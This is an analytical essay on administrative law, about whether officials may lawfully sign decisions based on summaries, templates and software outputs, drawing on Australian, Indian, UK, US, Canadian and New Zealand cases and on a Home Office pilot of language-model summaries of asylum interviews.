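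McClure and Theodorakakos argue that the High Court followed the wrong precedent. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the statute required an independent commissioner to investigate and report before the minister acted, whereas nothing required the department to summarise McQueen's letters. They think *Tickner* is closer. The High Court distinguished *Tickner* because the heritage statute expressly required the minister to consider representations, but it read the same duty into the migration statute, so the difference in wording seems to matter less.

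Their criticism has some force, but the two statutes are still worded differently. The heritage statute required the minister to consider both the report and the representations attached to it, which suggests that Parliament thought an account by someone else, even a professor who had studied the representations, would not be enough. The migration statute contains nothing similar. When Justice Brennan approved of summaries in *Peko-Wallsend*, he was describing the ordinary work of a department, not the commissioner's report.

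### The case for reliance, and its weak points

The first reason to let ministers rely on summaries is that they do not have time to read everything. In *Tickner*, there were more than 400 representations. A good summary may even improve a decision. In *Tervonen*, a 2007 extradition case, Justice Rares said that a full but succinct summary might help a minister exercise a discretion properly, depending on how much material there was.

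Lack of time does not explain McQueen's case well, however. His file would have taken about an hour to read. Hawke had made 15 decisions under the same part of the Migration Act in the 16 weeks ending on the day he decided McQueen's case, and there was no suggestion that he was dealing with another at the time. He could also have delegated the case. The High Court was also setting a rule for busier ministers and thicker files, but the same rule protects a minister who has time to read the file and does not read it.

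The argument is also that Parliament knows how departments work, so when it gives a minister a power it presumably expects officials to summarise the papers. The Full Court reasoned instead that Parliament had foreseen that ministers would be busy and had provided for this by allowing them to delegate, in which case the person affected could appeal to a tribunal. On this view, a minister without an hour to spare should have delegated the case. He should not have removed the appeal by deciding the case himself while reading less than the Full Court expected of a delegate.

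The statute's silence doesn't settle which view is right, since Parliament can override the High Court's reading by requiring ministers to read the documents, and could just as easily have overridden the Full Court's by permitting summaries. In practice, the choice determines who bears the burden until Parliament acts. The High Court's rule leaves it with people like McQueen, who must find a serious flaw in the summary. The Full Court's rule would have put it on ministers, requiring some hours' reading and probably leading to many disputes about whether they had read enough.

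The rule also rests on the department's expertise and impartiality. The High Court quoted Lord Diplock, an English judge, who said in *Bushell v Environment Secretary* (1981) that the law treats the collective knowledge of a minister's civil servants as the minister's own. He observed that departments remain when ministers change. If a minister's knowledge comes from officials, it makes little sense to object that the minister learned something from them.

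Boughey, who once worked in government, points out that this assumes a lot about officials. The minister may bring politics to a decision, but officials' advice is supposed to be expert and even-handed. She cites three Australian inquiries that found some public servants too anxious to please: the royal commission on Robodebt (the federal government's welfare debt programme), the Thodey review of the federal public service (2019), and a report by the Victorian Ombudsman (2023). All three pointed to insecure employment and a lack of merit-based appointments at senior levels. An official who worries that the minister won't accept a brief has a reason to soften the unwelcome parts, which could leave the summary slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate.

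Boughey found no reason to doubt the officials who wrote McQueen's brief. They drafted reasons only for refusal, which looks one-sided, but Justice Colvin attached no significance to this because the law required reasons only if the minister refused. Boughey concludes that the loss of a tribunal appeal may not change what a minister may rely on, but it makes the independence of the people who write the summary more important. Expertise also matters less for some kinds of material. An official may understand a medical report better than the minister does, but has no obvious advantage in reading a letter from a prisoner's child. Lord Diplock had civil servants in mind, so his reasoning would need still more development before it could cover a summary written by software.

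All of this depends on the summary being accurate and complete, and the rule does little to ensure that anyone finds out when it isn't. Suppose that Mr Shah's report on Ms Reed gives £1,000 and doesn't mention her payslips. If the law obliged Ms Cole to consider what Ms Reed had sent in, a court following the Australian cases could hardly treat the omission as minor, because the duplicate wage accounts for £600 of the £1,000. Ms Cole's decision would be open to challenge even though she had carefully read everything she was given. But somebody would have to spot the omission first, and Ms Reed could do that only if she saw the report.

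People affected by a decision have not always had that chance. In 1911 William Arlidge was appealing to the Local Government Board, a British government department, against Hampstead council's order to close a house. According to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP, Mr Cassel, said in a question about the procedure that inspectors took unsworn evidence and wrote confidential reports, that the Board decided on those reports, and that the person accused could not see them. If Cassel was right, Arlidge might have had to guess from the result whether an inspector had misunderstood him. McQueen could at least compare the department's submission with his own letters once the case was in court.

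In its complaint about persuasion, the Full Court objected to the same condition. It argued, in effect, that a summary can contain every fact and still be incomplete because it loses the force of the original. The High Court did not dismiss force altogether. It referred to *Carrascalao* (2017), in which the Full Court had warned that a summary may be inappropriate for a substantive argument that loses its force when summarised. The joint judgment noted that McQueen had not claimed this had happened to any of his arguments. An official's summary may therefore make a decision unlawful if it weakens a careful argument, but probably not if it only makes a letter less moving.

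### A photograph and a plea for mercy

The High Court allowed for cases in which a summary is not enough. A statute may expressly or by implication oblige the minister to read a particular document, as the heritage statute did in *Tickner*. Some material may also be unsuitable for summary. And if the department asks the minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider whether to do so. This last rule gives officials an incentive not to flag an important letter, because flagging it may create a legal duty that would not otherwise have arisen.

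Photographs are the standard example of material that is hard to summarize. In *Tickner*, Chief Justice Black said that if representations made important points with photographs, a minister had to see them in order to consider them. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones were more cautious. They thought he might be right in a particular case, depending on the statute, how much the photographs mattered and how well the summary dealt with them.

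Their caution seems justified, because photographs serve different purposes. If Ms Reed photographs her payslips, Ms Cole needs the employer, the dates and the amounts, and Mr Shah can type those out without losing anything. But if a community photographs a site to show how a proposed building would dominate it, the minister would learn almost nothing from "The applicants supplied photographs of the view", and a longer description would give the official's impression of the view. The minister would have to see the pictures, but not necessarily the original file, since an official could copy them into the summary.

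A plea for mercy is harder to summarise. On 11 June 2020, two days before McQueen was due to be released on parole, his partner, Mary Nunez, wrote to ask that he be allowed to stay with his family. She wrote that their children desperately needed his guidance, and that she would "never be complete without him". The next day officials took him into immigration detention. A summary can report that she asked for him to stay and described the effect on the children, but the Full Court thought it would still miss the poignancy of the letter, which came from the timing as much as from the words.

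Under the High Court's approach, the letter almost certainly doesn't qualify for an exception. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones said that tone and emotional impact, among other things, were not enough. The timing is a better argument, because the dates are facts that a summary can leave out. But McQueen would have had to show that the sequence was so important that a minister who didn't know it had not considered his case, and that would be difficult when the submission covered his family's situation in other ways.

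The Full Court had the stronger argument for a plea of this kind. An official can restate a claim that McQueen is unlikely to reoffend, and the minister can assess the restatement. But Nunez was also trying to make the minister feel something about her family, and a sentence reporting that she tried is no substitute for her letter. This matters when the law lets the minister act on any reason he or she finds good enough, including compassion. The High Court would answer that the minister may also give compassion no weight, so nobody can say that reading the letter would have changed anything. That is true, but it is equally true of the arguments and facts that the summary must include.

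Hawke didn't necessarily have to read all 213 pages, which included a 27-page printout of prison visits. Nunez's letter is fewer than 80 words long, so the department could have copied it into the submission in full.

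## What shows that the signer considered the case

Hawke could lawfully decide McQueen's case from a summary, but he still had to read the summary and think about it. Nobody else can directly observe whether a signer did this, so if someone claims that a signer never considered a case, a court has to rely on outward signs: how long the signer had, how many cases they signed at once, what they wrote on the file and whether the wording fits the case. An agency can also count how often its signers change the software's findings.

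### Forty-three minutes for 700 pages

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) contains an unusually detailed record of a signer's time. At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas and ordered their immediate release. Mr Taulahi, a Tongan citizen, had first come to Australia at 12, and Mr Carrascalao, born in East Timor, at seven. Both had past links to outlaw motorcycle gangs. About four hours later, with the men still in detention, the minister cancelled their visas again, signing Taulahi's cancellation at 8.18 pm and Carrascalao's at 8.25 pm.

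The department had emailed the papers to the minister's office at 7.37 and 7.43 pm. There were about 370 pages for Carrascalao and 330 for Taulahi. The judges allowed five minutes to print each set and calculated that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases. If he considered Taulahi's first, he had at most 30 minutes for that case and 13 for Carrascalao's. The judges held that this was too short for the "active intellectual process" the law required, and set both decisions aside.

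Forty-three minutes for 700 pages is less than four seconds a page, though the court accepted that the minister could use accurate summaries. The department's two submissions and two sets of draft reasons came to 41 pages, which is about a minute a page. But he also had to decide whether to open the attachments, which included a 65-page judgment on what was wrong with his earlier decisions, and the department had told him to decide "after considering all of the material". The judges also gave weight to the fact that the men had no right to be heard beforehand and that the minister's office had created the urgency itself. Two weeks earlier, his chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the men's release.

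Whether a given number of minutes was enough to consider the case therefore depends on what the signer had to read. After *McQueen*, a government lawyer would probably argue that the minister had to read only the 41 pages. That would make the case closer, though the department's instruction to consider everything would still count against the minister.

The time spent on a file is also poor evidence of whether the signer considered any single document in it. Carrascalao's solicitor had sent in letters that afternoon, and he argued separately that the minister had paid them only lip service. The same judges rejected this because the letters were short and the department had summarised them, so the minister could have considered them even if he had no time for the rest of the file.

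Part of this timeline exists only because the Chief Justice ordered the government to explain why it had not released the men at once. Someone like Ms Reed would usually know only the date of the decision.

### Eleven minutes or sixty-nine

Even a court may know when a signer finished considering a case but not when they started, as in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019). Frederick Chetcuti, who had come from Malta at the age of two, was finishing a 24-year sentence for murdering his wife when the minister cancelled his visa in March 2017. The minister later agreed that the court should quash that decision, and his office arranged for him to make a new one straight afterwards. On 14 August 2017, about 130 pages of material were on the minister's desk by 9.16 am. At 10.14 his office learned that the court had quashed the old decision,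 and at 10.25 he signed the new one.

The minister had 69 minutes if he started reading when the papers arrived, but only 11 if he waited for news from the court. His own lawyers conceded that 11 minutes was not enough. The judge who first heard the case noted that one 46-page attachment had taken more than 20 minutes to read. But he held that Chetcuti, who had no lawyer in court, had not proved that the minister waited to start reading.

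On appeal, two of the three judges thought the minister had probably started considering the submission after 10.14. The emails and office records supported both an earlier and a later start. A departmental lawyer had written at 10.14 that the minister was "now able to consider the submission", but someone had noted in the document system that it was for him to consider while he waited. The government did not call the liaison officer who had reported that the papers were on his desk. The two judges thought she probably knew when he had started, so her absence made them more confident that it was after 10.14.

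The two judges were also influenced by the statement at the top of the decision page that the minister had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti. There was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The judges reasoned that a minister who had spent enough time on the papers would probably have noticed and corrected the mistake.

The third judge, Justice O'Callaghan, thought a leftover stock phrase had no bearing on how long the minister had spent reading. He has a point, since someone can read a file carefully and skip the printed words at the top of a form. But if signers skip the sentence "I have considered all information before me", their signatures underneath it are poor evidence that they considered the information, which weakens the government's position. The judges in *Carrascalao* had accepted that the minister might sincerely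 have believed he had given everything "full consideration", but found that he could not have done so in the time.

Australian courts say they will not lightly find that a minister failed to consider a case, and the person challenging the decision must prove the failure with clear evidence. In *Burgess* (2018), a judge found that a minister had spent no more than 15 minutes on another visa cancellation and could not have reviewed the material properly. On the day Chetcuti won his appeal, a later minister cancelled his visa for the third time, after spending about an hour on the decision. The Federal Court of Australia judge who first heard the new challenge found several errors in the reasons but no failure to consider the case. Chetcuti appealed again.

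A very short review time, such as 11 minutes, can show that the signer did not read the papers, but a longer one, such as an hour, shows only that they had time to read them. An agency that has lost a case over haste could protect itself by delaying the signature, even if the signer read no more of the file.

### Approvals in bulk

Indian courts have drawn similar conclusions from the number of cases that an official approved in a day. After a tax raid, an assessing officer below the rank of Joint Commissioner needs a Joint Commissioner's prior approval to issue an assessment. The Income Tax Act requires this for "each assessment year".

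In the Delhi High Court's *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax -15 versus Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024), the tax department had raised Nayyar's taxable income for one year from about 1.8 million rupees to about 52 million. According to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, the assessing officer submitted the draft orders on 30 December 2018, and a senior official approved them the same day. Another taxpayer in the group, Neetu Nayyar, learned through a Right to Information request that the official had approved 43 cases that day. A single approval covered seven years of Shiv Kumar Nayyar's taxes, and nothing in it indicated that the official had read the drafts.

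The tax department argued that same-day approval proved nothing, because the official had been involved in the case from the start. The court was not persuaded and left the tribunal's ruling that the assessment was illegal in place. It relied partly on *Sapna Gupta* (2022), in which the Allahabad High Court considered it humanly impossible for an official to examine the records of 85 cases in one day.

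In an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work, 43 cases would get about 11 minutes each and 85 would get less than six. These are averages, so the official might have spent an hour on a hard case and approved easy ones quickly. The number of approvals can also overstate how much the official had to read. Fourteen of the 43 cases were seven tax years each for two people, whose papers for different years presumably overlapped. In ITAT's *Sohan Lal Singla Vs. DCIT*, a taxpayer's lawyer alleged that an official had approved 147 assessment years for 21 taxpayers in a day, though the tribunal did not make that finding. But Indian law requires approval for each year, so an official can't treat seven years as one case just because they share a file.

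A ruling excerpted on TaxTMI, a tax information website, describes an official who approved 246 draft assessments in a single letter. A bulk approval does not by itself show that the official rushed the reading, since an official could in principle study 246 drafts over several weeks and then sign one letter. The evidence against the official in Nayyar's case was stronger because the drafts arrived on the day of the approval. That official may have known the investigation well, but could hardly have studied the finished drafts before that day.

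In *Computer Sciences*, the US Tax Court accepted a supervisor's same-day approval of a penalty because the statute required only approval. Indian courts have interpreted "approval" as requiring the official to think independently about each case, so an approval can be invalid if the official had too little time to do that.

### Notes and stock phrases

Some officials write a few words beside their signature. Taxguru's *CIT Vs M/s. S. Goyanka Lime and Chemicals Ltd* summarises a case in which a Joint Commissioner had to authorise the reopening of a tax assessment and wrote only "Yes, I am satisfied" on the form. The Madhya Pradesh High Court held that he had acted mechanically, as if his job were just to sign, and that the reopening was invalid. The tax department petitioned the Supreme Court of India, where two judges dismissed the petition in one sentence without giving reasons (*Commissioner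 Of Income Tax Jabalpur vs M/S. S. Goyanka Lime And Chemical*, 2015). The dismissal is therefore little evidence of whether they agreed with the High Court.

In *Serajuddin* (2023), which the Delhi High Court quoted in Nayyar's case, the Orissa High Court held that writing "seen" or "approved" is not enough either. It wanted some indication that the official had examined the drafts and found that they met the legal requirements, though it did not ask for elaborate reasons.

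The Joint Commissioner who wrote "Yes, I am satisfied" could have spent a morning on the file before agreeing with it. The phrase is weak evidence either way of whether he considered the case, so the result depends on who has to supply better evidence. The Indian courts in effect expected the official to leave some trace of his thinking, whereas in Australia the person challenging the decision has to prove that the official didn't consider the case.

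A department can easily satisfy the Indian courts' demand without changing how its officials work. If a court wants evidence that the official read the drafts, the department can print "I have read the drafts" on every approval form. The Australian minister's form already had a similar sentence, and in Chetcuti's case it was false.

A note is better evidence if the signer could not have written it without reading the papers. Ms Cole could write "I have considered all the evidence" on any file. If she writes "Two payroll entries for the same month. Did the employer send one twice?", she must have looked at the entries or at least a report that listed them. The American supervisor's handwritten record of the company's arguments was evidence of this sort. So were the circles on the Australian minister's forms, though they proved much less. The judges in *Carrascalao* accepted that he must have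 read each recommendation to circle a response, but the recommendations took up only a page of each submission.

Unchanged drafts are harder to interpret, because signers leave a draft alone both when they agree with it and when they haven't read it. Officials who know a minister's views may also write drafts that need no changes. The minister altered nothing in the reasons he signed for Carrascalao and Taulahi, and Hawke altered nothing in McQueen's case. In another visa case, the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal in which the appellant objected to a minister's practice of signing other people's drafts unchanged.

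Wording that doesn't fit the case is more useful evidence. Suppose Mr Shah's template states that the claimant has sent no documents, and Ms Cole signs it while Ms Reed's payslips are in the file. Ms Cole did not compare the report with the file, though she may have read the report carefully.

A correction can be good evidence that someone was paying attention, but that person may not have been the signer. At 8.03 pm on the night of the second cancellations, a member of the minister's staff telephoned the department about typing errors in Carrascalao's papers. Somebody in the office had read them closely, but the call doesn't show that the minister had.

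### What an override rate can prove

Someone looking at thousands of decisions could use the override rate instead. But if signers almost never change a finding, the rate alone can't show whether they are rubber-stamping, as a critic may conclude, or the software is accurate, as the agency may conclude.

Suppose the software in Ms Reed's agency produces 10,000 overpayment findings a year and managers change 50 of them, an override rate of 0.5%. If 5% of the findings are wrong, there are 500 errors, and the managers corrected at most 50 and signed at least 450. If only 0.5% are wrong, there are 50 errors, and the managers could have corrected them all with the 50 changes.

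| Findings that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 findings | Most that 50 changes could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | All of them |
| 1% | 100 | Half |
| 5% | 500 | A tenth |
| 10% | 1,000 | A twentieth |

Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that signers can have caught, capped at 100%. The true share may be much lower, because some changes may themselves be mistakes. If the managers changed 50 correct findings and missed all 500 errors, the override rate would still be 0.5%, but the number of wrong decisions would rise to 550. A change can also replace one wrong figure with another. If Ms Cole confused Ms Reed's undeclared earnings with the overpayment and cut the £1,000 to £800, the agency would record an override and still charge Ms Reed twice what she owes.

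A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. If 5% of 10,000 findings are wrong and managers change 8%, they make 800 changes when there are only 500 errors, so at least 300 of those changes must alter correct findings.

The override rate also depends on where the agency counts changes. If Mr Shah corrects the sum before he writes his report, Ms Cole has nothing to override. Her override rate could be zero because he catches the errors, or because neither of them checks anything. To see who changed the figure, the agency would have to compare the software's original with the figures in the report and the final decision.

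The figure Ben Spencer wanted from the Department for Work and Pensions also could not have shown how often officials should have disagreed with a model.

To find that out, the agency needs an estimate of the error rate that doesn't come from the signers. Successful appeals are a poor measure because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. The agency could have someone re-examine a random sample of signed decisions against the original records, or plant known errors among the findings and count how many the signers catch. If it re-examined 400 of the 9,950 findings that managers left unchanged and 18 were wrong, that would suggest about 450 uncorrected errors in the year, so the managers would have caught at most a tenth of all errors.

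Detecting rare errors requires a larger sample. If 0.5% of the unchanged findings were wrong, a sample of 400 would contain no errors about one time in seven, and the agency might wrongly conclude that its managers had missed nothing.

Comparing signers can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose the agency assigns cases at random, and over several thousand cases each, Ms Cole changes 0.1% of findings while a colleague changes 4%. Random assignment should give them about the same share of wrong findings, so either Ms Cole is missing a lot of errors or her colleague is changing a lot of correct findings. The agency would have to open some of the files to find out which.

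## When the report rests on, or is written by, a machine

Much of what reaches a signer like Ms Cole now comes from software, and the rulings so far don't settle whether she may rely on a program as she relies on Mr Shah.

### Lord Sales on software and the Carltona principle

In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, told the annual conference of the UK government's lawyers that nobody can assume the Carltona principle extends to an automated system. A statute that lets a minister delegate to a person also doesn't necessarily let the minister "delegate" to a program, since Parliament often hadn't thought about automation when it passed the Act. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the power to decide in this way.

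Sales thought this question might cause little difficulty where software only assists an official who actively decides the case. It becomes serious where officials only supervise a system and take no part in individual decisions. For discretionary powers, he drew on older cases about advice, in which courts allowed a decision-maker to consult others as long as those others did not dictate the result. Using software could likewise be lawful if the human decision-maker can show meaningful rather than token oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data.

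Ms Cole has the authority to change the £1,000. Her competence is less certain if she doesn't know how the software matches payroll records. The condition about relevant data is the hardest to apply, because Sales didn't say whether she must look at the payslips herself or can rely on an accurate account of them. If she must look at them, Sales would demand more of someone using software than the High Court of Australia demanded of Hawke. If an account is enough, she still can't tell from it what it leaves out. Sales set out his conditions in a lecture, not a judgment, so an agency that meets them could still lose in court.

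### Four reasons for relying on a preparer

Ms Cole has several good reasons to rely on Mr Shah, but not all of them apply to software. He might have copied the £1,000 into the report she receives, he might have checked it against the payslips, or a language model (a program that generates text) might have drafted the report.

Mr Shah knows the benefit rules, which is one reason to trust him. But his knowledge helps Ms Cole only if he compared the records himself. If he copied the figure from the matching software, the only expertise behind it is that of whoever built the software.

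Language models are harder to classify. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the American law professor Pasquale (2025) rejects the comparison with a clerk who drafts memos for a judge. Pasquale argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text. This is a good reason to be wary of a model's account of somebody's hardship, but it doesn't establish that the account will be wrong. Some tasks, such as spotting a duplicate payslip, also require little experience of life.

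Officials also rely on instruments they can't explain. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm needs to know that the thermometer is accurate, not how it works. An agency could similarly test its payroll matching on cases where it already knows the answer. It would have more trouble testing summaries of letters from people pleading hardship, since two careful officials might summarise the same letter differently.

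Boughey worried that officials in insecure jobs would soften a brief to please the minister. A program has no job to lose, but people write its instructions, and those can also slant a brief. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) points out that a language model depends on its instructions, and that nothing guarantees staff won't change them from case to case. One sentence in a standing instruction could slant every brief in the agency, while an official would have to slant them one at a time.

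If Mr Shah copies the figure, he passes on any bias in the software. He can correct Ms Reed's sum by checking it, but he can't tell from her file whether the software flags people like her too often. Sales warned that bias in an opaque system may be very difficult to detect until the system has produced enough decisions to reveal a pattern.

Mr Shah can also answer for his report. If he checked the payslips, he can tell Ms Cole which months he compared. If he copied the figure, he can admit it and face the consequences, though he can't explain the £1,000. A language model will also respond to questions about its draft, but its response is newly generated text and may not reflect how the draft was produced. Sales thought courts should be careful with explanations that an agency offers after the event, especially when the official responsible for a system can't explain its result.

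The remaining issue is accuracy, which in *McQueen* the High Court of Australia made a condition for relying on a summary. A figure that Mr Shah copies from the software is exactly as accurate as the software, even with his name on the report, and checking it improves accuracy to the extent that he catches errors. When a language model writes the report, the agency has to measure the model's accuracy, as the British government did with summaries of asylum interviews.

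### Summaries of asylum interviews

Officials at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, spend substantial time analysing transcripts of asylum interviews. Between May and December 2024, the department ran small pilots of two tools, one that uses a large language model to summarise the transcripts and another that searches its policy information on asylum seekers' home countries. It described both as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision-making process. Open Rights Group says the search tool is already available to all asylum decision-makers.

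Alex Norris, a minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. That implies about 49 minutes a case with a summary and 72 without.

Technical specialists read every summary before any decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases proceeded as usual. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, which reproduces another ministerial answer, adds that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. At the time of that answer, the department was not yet using the tool operationally.

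The officials therefore saved their 23 minutes on summaries that specialists had already screened. The figure compares the officials' reading times, so it presumably leaves out the time spent screening. If the Home Office kept the screening, it would have to subtract that time from the saving. Without it, about 90 defective summaries in every thousand would reach the people deciding claims, unless the tool has improved.

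Some errors may have got through even in the pilot. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. Some also said it gave no references to the transcript.

The 9% figure doesn't separate summaries that were wrong from those that left something out. Open Rights Group notes that how it varies by nationality, language and level of complexity is also unknown. Results could be much worse than average for, say, long interviews through an interpreter.

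In April 2026 an MP asked how the department was preventing caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that the department had designed the tool with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind, so officials could not use it to decide a claim. That principle leaves the decision to an official but doesn't help the official notice when a summary is missing something.

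### Why an omission is harder to notice

Suppose a man tells his interviewer that soldiers detained him in March and again in June. If the summary puts the March detention in the wrong year, the date may conflict with his travel records, and an attentive official might catch the error. If the summary leaves out the June detention, the official reads a coherent account of a single detention, sees no inconsistency, and may refuse the claim partly because the danger seems to have passed.

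An official reading a summary may doubt a false statement, but to notice an omission they have to know from some other source what the summary should contain, which usually means reading the transcript. An omission isn't suspicious in itself, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

An omission also takes longer to check. If the summary gives a page reference for each statement, the official can verify the March date in a minute. But it has no reference for the passage about June, which it leaves out. To find that passage, the official would have to read the whole transcript, losing the time the summary was meant to save.

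Ms Cole could ask Mr Shah whether he left anything out, and if he read the file he may remember. She could put the same question to a language model with access to the file. It might find the payslips on a second pass, or it might reply that nothing was missing.

Asylum seekers are best placed to find omissions in a summary of their own interview. The man in the interview would probably spot the missing detention at once, because he knows what he said. But he wouldn't see the summary, according to a legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN, which states that the Home Office doesn't share the asylum tools' output with applicants. The lawyers who wrote the opinion understand that applicants don't even learn that the department will use AI. They warn that the tools may "filter out" crucial information, and argue that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate the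 tools' performance before deploying them. A court might reject that argument.

### Screens that shape the explanation

Even when a person supplies all the reasoning, software can affect what a report omits. The US Social Security Administration requires examiners who make initial decisions on disability benefits to use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). According to *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026), the examiner works through screens and required fields that follow a five-step test in the regulations. The answers go into a standardised Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official explanation. Administrative law judges and federal courts read it when they review the case.

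Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer writing in a personal capacity, argues that if eCAT's screens don't accommodate a lawful line of reasoning, it never enters the explanation. A judge who later reads the explanation has no reason to ask why that reasoning is absent, and may assume the examiner considered it and set it aside. His example comes from version 9.0, when the agency configured eCAT to stop examiners from inadvertently using rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency changed the software without amending the regulation.

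The example shows that an agency can influence how examiners reason through the screens they use, but it doesn't show that the agency led anyone to reason wrongly. Stopping examiners from applying a rule by accident may well have prevented mistakes, and a required field can make someone address a step they would otherwise have skipped.

Talbert considers another of his examples stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options its detention risk assessment software could recommend, and one study estimated that this halved releases. A supervisor could then review every recommendation carefully and never see one for release.

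A language model can also write the reasons for a decision. Nevada planned to use one for rulings on unemployment benefits, according to press reports that Pasquale quotes. It would recommend a result based on the hearing transcript and the evidence, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the document or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. This gives a referee in a hurry a reason to agree. Experts have warned that a court might be unable to overturn the result, because a court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

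Pasquale argues that the law should treat thinking about a case as a duty that nobody may delegate. He relies on Justice Kiefel's criticism of summaries in *Tickner*, but that criticism has carried less weight in Australia since *McQueen*. A challenger there might therefore need to show more than that the signer read only the software's summary.

### When an official's name is on the software's work

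A Canadian judge treated the software behind a decision as irrelevant in *Haghshenas* (2023), one of the cases in CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. A visa officer in Ankara had refused a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada when the permit ended. The applicant argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, in the form of a program called Chinook.

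Justice Brown accepted, in a passage quoted by the legal blog BC Injury Law, that AI had "assembled" some of the input, but he found that an officer had made the decision. CILA reports that he therefore concluded the use of AI was "irrelevant". The court would ask only whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable.

Nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked, and the government did not rebut the applicant's description of it. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the immigration department (IRCC) says that Chinook doesn't use AI for decision-making and makes no recommendations. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) adds that officers still review what applicants submit, and that the department built the tool in Microsoft Excel. If this is right,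 *Haghshenas* was about a spreadsheet tool and is weak authority for a program that recommends refusals or writes the summary an officer reads.

The judge's approach also leaves it to the applicant to find out what the software did to the file. In *Mehrara* (2024), another Chinook case, a court considered how much applicants are entitled to know about such tools. Administrative Law Matters summed up the answer as "not much at all".

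In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that no official had read. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, keyed some details into a template. The system then generated and sent a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, a sum "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never waived the interest, and agreed to remit only a very small part.

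All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. A decision required both a conclusion and an outward act, and Celantano, who mistakenly believed he lacked the authority, had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

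Justice Kerr dissented. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to depend on automated systems, and said the legal concept of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies made decisions. He compared Pintarich's letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it and signs without checking, and thought the tax office could not disown either letter. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, used the case to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit government by computer. The High Court of Australia refused to hear an appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

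Under the majority's test, Ms Cole's hasty approval of the £1,000 is probably still a decision. She concluded that the agency should recover the money, even if her only reason was the report's recommendation, whereas Celantano had reached no view on the interest. The test would matter more if software sent the demand and no official had looked at the case. In *Pintarich*, though, the agency benefited from its own official's failure to read the letter.

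### Who answers for a wrong record

New Zealand's courts have come closer to holding an agency responsible for its software whether or not an official thought about the output. The Ministry of Justice there uses a computer system to produce reports of people's convictions. Allan Yorston's report gave his sentencing dates as his conviction dates, although the court had convicted him earlier. The system recorded the conviction date correctly at first, but the report showed the sentencing date in its place once the court passed sentence, so someone who tested a report before sentencing would have found nothing wrong.

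In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), three judges of New Zealand's Court of Appeal disagreed with a High Court judge who had held that he had no jurisdiction because producing the report was "essentially mechanical". The ministry operated and oversaw the system, so it seemed to the appeal judges that the ministry was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, and that a court must be able to review how the ministry used its power to produce reports.

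Yorston still lost, because the ministry had already corrected his report by deleting the column of conviction dates. This replaced a false statement with a presumably harmless omission. The judges left the limits of review for another case, but they were concerned that two kinds of report from the same system contained errors, since courts rely on criminal histories for sentencing every day. In July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand shared that concern but refused permission for a further appeal (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026).

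In its commentary *Automation under review*, the law firm Simpson Grierson expects later challenges to focus more on how agencies design, test and correct their systems than on single outputs. That would make it easier to hold agencies answerable, since a claimant would not need to find an official who made the mistake. It would help a sentencing judge less, because the judge would still see only a plausible date on an official report.

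### Fitting over-reliance into judicial review

Ms Reed could also challenge how officials used the software. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) argue that the existing grounds on which English courts review official decisions could cover automation bias, although the courts had not yet applied them to it.

If Ms Cole follows the flag and ignores the payslips, she may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. If she uses an output for a purpose it was not meant to serve, such as treating a score that selects claims for review as proof of dishonesty, she may have taken account of an irrelevant consideration or made an error of fact. An official who follows every prompt without reflection may unlawfully "fetter" a discretion, that is, treat a choice as already made. Relying too heavily on the prompt may also breach the duty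 to make sufficient inquiries into the facts.

These grounds suit different parts of Ms Reed's case. The size of the overpayment is a matter of fact, so a complaint about it would concern the payslips or the lack of inquiry. Fettering fits better if the agency can choose whether or how fast to recover the money and Ms Cole always accepts the software's repayment plan.

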